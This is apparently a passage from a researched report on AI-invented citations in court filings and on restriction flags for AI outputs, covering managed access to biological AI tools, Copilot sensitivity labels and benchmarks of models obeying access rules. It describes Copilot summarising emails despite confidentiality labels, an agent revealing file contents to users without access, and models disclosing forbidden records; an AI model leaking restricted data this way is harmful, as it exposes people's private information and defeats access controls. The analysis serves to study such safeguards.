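Lawyers have even more reason to check AI answers than the participants in these experiments, because they are personally responsible for what they file. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes this early case and many that followed.

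Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented AI material, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. By 23 November 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), up from 712 at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). A separate British tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

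Most of the people in Charlotin's database were representing themselves, but Hicks reports more than 800 cases involving licensed lawyers. The database also includes a Quebec arbitrator whose award relied on authorities that did not exist, so a court annulled it.

These cases show that disclaimers do not stop every professional from filing unchecked AI text. They can't show how often disclaimers work, because the database leaves out lawyers who read the notice, check their citations and remove the fake ones. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI or how many invented cases went unnoticed. It is also uncertain which notices the lawyers saw. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found that 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers did not identify the AI tool. ChatGPT was the tool named most often, but some entries named research products sold to lawyers.

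The causes probably differ too. In 2023, a lawyer might not have known that a chatbot could invent a case, and she could have learned this from a disclaimer. A lawyer who knows it but files a brief unchecked to save time is taking a shortcut, and one who means to check but forgets has had a lapse. Neither would learn anything new from the disclaimer. Riana Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, observes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses.

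Some incidents also involve deliberate dishonesty. WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026) describes a lawyer who cited four invented cases in a lawsuit against the city of Cleveland. The court found that she also made false statements to a judge who asked where the cases came from. Even if she first copied the cases by accident, a warning about accuracy would not have addressed those false statements.

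New cases have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. If Charlotin is right, the decline came mainly from AI making fewer errors, not from persuading people to look for them.

Part of the fall may be temporary, because cases can take time to reach the database. Robert's figures for 2026, including 117 cases so far in the fourth quarter, add up to 1,390. That leaves 944 from earlier years, but the database held only 712 at the end of 2025. Charlotin has apparently added more than 200 older cases since then, so the counts for the latest quarters may also grow.

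A lawyer can now easily check whether a case exists. Free Law Project, the non-profit for which Hicks writes, offers a free tool that looks up a citation and takes the user to the case. A version for software developers can check every citation in a brief and flag those it cannot find. Unlike a disclaimer, these flags show the lawyer which citations to examine.

The tool cannot check whether a real case supports the point the lawyer cites it for. The Ohio lawyer had cited invented cases and also misrepresented real ones, which a lookup would not have flagged. A lawyer who sees that every case cited in her brief exists may feel less need to read them, just as the doctors were less likely to question a wrong answer that seemed to have a source.

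## How could restriction flags work on AI outputs and tool results?

Unlike a citation checker, a restriction flag is for AI output that may be entirely correct but that only some people may see.

Suppose a researcher has permission to use a national registry of patients with a rare blood disorder. She asks an AI assistant how many patients live in each district. The assistant queries the registry and receives a tool result, which is the data a program or database returns when an AI system calls it. The assistant then gives her a table in which one row shows three patients in a small town. Only members of her project may see counts below five, because neighbours could identify the patients. She pastes the table into a shared draft that a co-author outside the project can open.

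She was allowed to ask the question and see the answer. The misuse happens when she pastes it, either because she doesn't know the rule about small counts or because she has forgotten who can read the draft. A flag could help at several points, and the system could also lose it at each of them:

| Step | What a flag could do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The registry returns the counts | Mark the small count "project members only" | The registry sends bare numbers |
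| The assistant writes the answer | Carry over to the answer | The assistant keeps the numbers and drops the flag |
| The researcher reads the answer | Appear beside the row | She overlooks it |
| She pastes the table | Carry over to the draft, or trigger a prompt | The paste transfers only plain text |
| The co-author opens the draft | Show him the restriction | His software doesn't display it |

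### Managed access and the honest user

The researcher has already passed a check under managed access, which gives a tool, or its fuller outputs, only to users whose identity and purpose have been verified. Its main aim is to keep out people who intend harm. Several recent proposals for managed access concern biology, where some AI tools could help design dangerous pathogens.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), sorts these tools into four risk levels. The access checks depend on a tool's risk level and on whether users receive the whole model or only send it requests through an application programming interface (API), which keeps the model under the host's control.

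| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

An institutional email address may be enough to show that a user is legitimate. The host might check identity documents and publications to confirm a reason for access, and ask for funding documents to confirm a project. Carter and Butchello recommend licences that let users share level 2 models only with other legitimate users and forbid sharing level 3 and 4 models. These terms restrict the model, but the researcher's mistake involves an output.

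An API also lets the host monitor requests. Software might raise a flag when someone asks a general-purpose tool for designs related to a high-risk pathogen, and the host could then contact the user or refuse the request. This flag mainly alerts the host and does not show the user which parts of an answer she must not share.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes sorting each of a language model's answers into a category by subject and risk, then checking whether the user has the credentials for the answer's category. A verified user would receive the answer, while a user without the credentials could see a message naming the verification she needs. Since the system would already have categorized the answer, it could easily print the restriction beside it, and a verified user would then know that some of her colleagues may not be cleared to see it.

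*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) borrows from the "know your customer" checks that banks use against money laundering. A research institution vouches for each user, software screens the outputs, and the host looks for activity that doesn't fit the user's stated purpose. For example, if an influenza vaccine developer produced sequences resembling viral proteins, the system would flag them and a reviewer would let the work continue. The same sequences from someone who claimed to study mitochondrial genomes would lead to a closer review.

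This comparison would not catch the registry researcher, because her question fits her project. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that no access system fully stops a malicious insider. An honest insider who passes on an output without realising it is restricted is a separate problem, and more thorough identity checks would not solve it.

Companies already run programmes that control who receives a tool or dataset, according to Carter and Butchello. Anyone can use a version of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, through an API, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download the model. EvolutionaryScale offers its ESM3 model through an API and publishes a smaller version for academic research. Microsoft and the biosecurity organisation IBBIS offer tiered access to sensitive data and tools from a study of how well DNA suppliers screen orders.

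None of the three proposals measures how flags affect users. Carter and Butchello drew on interviews and a workshop, while Wybitul and Feldman and colleagues describe untested designs.

Trusted research environments offer more protection against the researcher's mistake. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that approved users of these systems bring their analysis to the data, and only outputs that have passed a risk check can leave. OpenSAFELY, which holds English health records, works this way. A checker would probably notice the row with three patients before the table reached the draft. However, the researcher would have to wait for every table, and she could still retype a number she had seen on the screen.

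### Do office assistants pass labels on?

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, uses the same sensitivity labels as the company's data-loss-prevention software. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* explains that when a chat draws on several labelled items, the user sees the highest-ranking label. If a label encrypts a file, Copilot returns the file's content only to users who have permission to copy from it.

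New documents can inherit labels too. According to Microsoft, when Copilot drafts text from labelled files, the new document takes the highest label among them, even if this replaces a lower one that someone chose by hand. If Copilot cannot apply the label, for example because the user isn't allowed to change the existing one, it does not add the text. This is a sensible default because restricted text would otherwise be added without its restriction.

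Microsoft also lists cases in which the label is lost:

- A label on a team or site does not pass to the items inside it. Copilot can summarise messages from a team marked Confidential without showing any label.
- Copilot does not recognise labels that protect Teams chats.
- An answer about a labelled meeting's agenda shows the label, but an answer about its date or recipients does not.
- Copilot Chat does not recognise labels on data that it gets from outside sources through plug-ins.

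The researcher's registry could well be an outside source of this kind. If so, any label on it would be lost at the first step. Microsoft points out that outside data seldom has such labels, but then there is no flag to inherit.

Some of the gaps are closing. Microsoft's *Sensitivity label inheritance for Teams meeting artifacts* (2026) announced that, starting in mid-2026, meeting transcripts and recordings would be able to inherit labels if administrators turn the feature on. But the co-author still might not see the label, because Microsoft's apps do not show an organisation's labels to guests or people in other organisations.

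Another Microsoft assistant, Channel Agent, answers questions in a Teams channel that several people can read. It checks only whether the person asking may see the source, so its answer can reveal a file's contents to members who cannot open the file. Microsoft warns the person asking about this risk. The warning would be easier to act on if it listed the members who lack access.

Taking the highest label also creates unnecessary markings. Suppose that 2% of an organisation's files are Highly Confidential and that each answer draws on 20 files picked at random. The share of answers that carry the top label is

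1 − 0.98^20 = 0.33,

or 33%. Real answers draw on related files, so the true share could be higher or lower. But many of these answers would contain nothing sensitive from the file that triggered the label.

### The Copilot email bug

In early 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Chat summarised emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders despite "Confidential" labels and rules meant to exclude them. Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* dates the first detection of the problem to 21 January. Inboxes appear to have been unaffected, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Microsoft confirmed the error, attributed it to its code and began releasing a fix in early February.

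It is less clear that anyone saw an email they had no right to see. Microsoft told the BBC that the user had written the emails, according to the web portal GMX. It also said that the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see", as quoted in TahawulTech's *Error sees Microsoft Copilot gain access to confidential emails*. An incident database entry, OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), refers to "privacy breaches", but an AI system wrote that summary, and the phrase may only mean that Copilot processed the emails without permission. By mid-February, Microsoft had not disclosed how many organisations were affected, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026).

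The incident shows that a correctly applied label can fail without the author having any reason to notice. An author may properly read a summary of her own email, but if the summary has lost its label, she has one less reminder before she pastes it elsewhere. The incident is not evidence that people ignore labels, because the failure was in the software.

### When software reads the flag

Software could also act on a flag before anyone sees the answer. If the registry marked the small count "project members only", the assistant could leave that row out of a draft for outside readers. This works only if the language model reliably follows such restrictions.

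In *ACCESS DENIED INC*, Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025) tested seven models on questions about the staff of an invented company. Each question came with the relevant employee's record, five other records and two simple rules. Employees could see all their own data, and the only others who could see it were their supervisor and the human resources department. In *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer, mostly small models and gave two of them extra training on correct responses.

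| Model | Year of study | Permitted requests handled correctly | Forbidden requests handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 2025 | 96% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 84% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2025 | 98% | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | 2026 | 99% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2026 | 96% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B after extra training | 2026 | 97% | 57% |

Llama 3.3 did very well on permitted requests mainly because it answered nearly everything. The extra training made Qwen3-8B refuse far more often without hurting its performance on permitted requests, but its score on a general reasoning test fell from 77% to 68%.

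These models are old or small, so the results are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. The models also received general rules instead of flags on individual records. A flag might be easier to follow, because the model would not have to work out who supervises whom, but neither study tested this.

Both papers call the forbidden requests "malicious", but an honest new employee who doesn't know the rules could ask for a colleague's salary in the same words. A correct refusal would therefore prevent some accidents as well as some deliberate breaches. It would not help the registry researcher, who is entitled to her answer. To help her, the software would have to compare the restriction with the list of people who can open the draft. Ordinary access-control software can do this without a language model's judgement, as long as the flag and the list are accurate.

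Even perfect obedience to the rules would not stop people from inferring restricted facts. The 2026 paper gives a formula for how much someone can learn from information she is allowed to see. If there are *G* possible values and she guesses correctly with probability *P*, her advantage over blind guessing is

(*P* − 1/*G*) / (1 − 1/*G*).

Zero means that she does no better than chance, and 1 means that she is always right. Suppose that salaries fall into four bands and that job titles let her guess the right band 70% of the time. Her advantage is

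(0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60,

and refusing to reveal salaries cannot reduce it. The registry table has a similar weakness. If the researcher deletes the row with three patients but leaves the national total, her co-author can subtract the other rows and recover the number. A flag on that row alone would therefore miss part of the problem.

### Which findings carry over to AI outputs?

The case for specific wording, drawn mainly from the hospital prompts, also applies well to flags on AI outputs and tool results. A flag might read "Row 4 is for project members only. One reader of this draft is outside the project." The first sentence informs a user who doesn't know the rule, and the second could help one who has overlooked who can read the draft. A tag that reads only "Sensitive" would do neither. Microsoft says that labelling becomes noticeably less effective when users have more than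 five main labels, though it gives no figures. It is therefore better to put the details in the flag's text than to add more labels.

Timing is harder to get right. An email prompt can appear just before the sender makes the mistake, but the researcher may keep an AI answer in her notes for weeks before pasting it. The draft may also be private when she pastes the table, and a colleague who never saw the flag may later add the outside reader. A system would need to check the restriction when someone pastes the text and whenever the list of readers changes.

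If the flag appeared on every restricted answer, specialists would see it constantly. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for all questions about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries to a general AI system, but it could affect most of a virologist's queries. People would probably become habituated to the flag, as the testers who approved dangerous commands seem to have done. The system would interrupt people much less if it flagged the answer quietly and prompted them only when the restricted text was about to reach someone without permission.

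That design also makes detection more accurate. An inherited flag depends on the source's label, so software doesn't have to guess from an answer's wording whether the answer is sensitive, although the flag may also cover harmless parts. Comparing the flag with the list of readers removes alarms about allowed transfers. The system will still miss sensitive answers when the source has no label or the system drops it, which is especially a problem if users take an unflagged answer as permission to share.

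Evidence from fixed labels applies least well once text is copied. When someone retypes a number from a file into a chat, the file's label does not go with it. The American strike details lost their SECRET marking in much the same way when they reached Signal. Writing "(project members only)" beside the number, like the mark on a classified paragraph, would make the restriction more likely to survive an ordinary copy and paste. Someone could still delete the note, or an AI system could drop it while shortening the draft.

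A restriction that is copied along with the data can also remain after it is no longer needed. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend lifting restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a major outbreak, so that scientists can share it quickly. Copies that still carry the old restriction could then discourage sharing that the rules allow. Including a date or a link to the current rule in the flag would help.

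How much effort compliance takes depends on what the system offers besides a warning. If the researcher can click once to replace small counts with "fewer than 5" and adjust the totals so that nobody can work out the hidden numbers, following the rule is nearly as easy as breaking it. If she must wait a week for the registry's approval, she has a reason to override the prompt or send the table another way. This finding should apply to restricted AI outputs because it concerns the effort of a task more than the kind of warning, but nobody has tested it there.

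### How large would a trial have to be?

A trial could compare users who see a restriction flag with users who don't. Suppose that users wrongly pass on 1 in every 1,000 outputs without a flag, and that the flag reduces this to 0.7. This is a 30% reduction, the same as the delayed patient prompt achieved in New York. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of outputs in each group is approximately

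*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. With 0.001 and 0.0007,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.000999 + 0.0006995) / 0.0003² ≈ 148,000.

The researchers would expect about 148 wrongful transfers without the flag and 104 with it. If the flag achieved only a 16% reduction, as the one-click patient check did, they would need about 563,000 outputs in each group.

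These figures are correct only if outputs are independent, but a careless user may make the same mistake repeatedly. To adjust for this, researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of outputs per user and *r* measures how similar one user's outputs are in their risk of a wrongful transfer. With 100 outputs per user and an *r* of 0.01, the multiplier is 1.99, so each group needs about 295,000 outputs from 2,950 users. With 20 outputs per user, each group needs about 176,000 outputs but 8,800 users. Assigning whole project teams to one version would keep colleagues from seeing flags from the other version in shared drafts, but it would usually increase the required sample further.

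Checking only restricted outputs would take less work. If one output in ten is restricted and all the wrongful transfers come from these, the rates become 10 and 7 per 1,000 restricted outputs, and each group needs about 14,700 of them. The organisation would still have to generate about 147,000 outputs in each group to get that many.

A much smaller experiment could show each user one invented restricted output, either with or without a flag. If 20% of users shared the output without a flag and 14% shared it with one, about 610 users in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The test would help in choosing a flag design, but it would not show whether the flag still works after months of use, because each user would see only one output.

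In the larger trial, software should record the restriction in both groups but show it to only one. The software could then compare each draft's readers with the people allowed to see its contents, so the researchers wouldn't have to rely on users to report mistakes. If outside readers couldn't open a draft until this check had finished, the researchers could count a wrongful transfer without exposing a patient's information.
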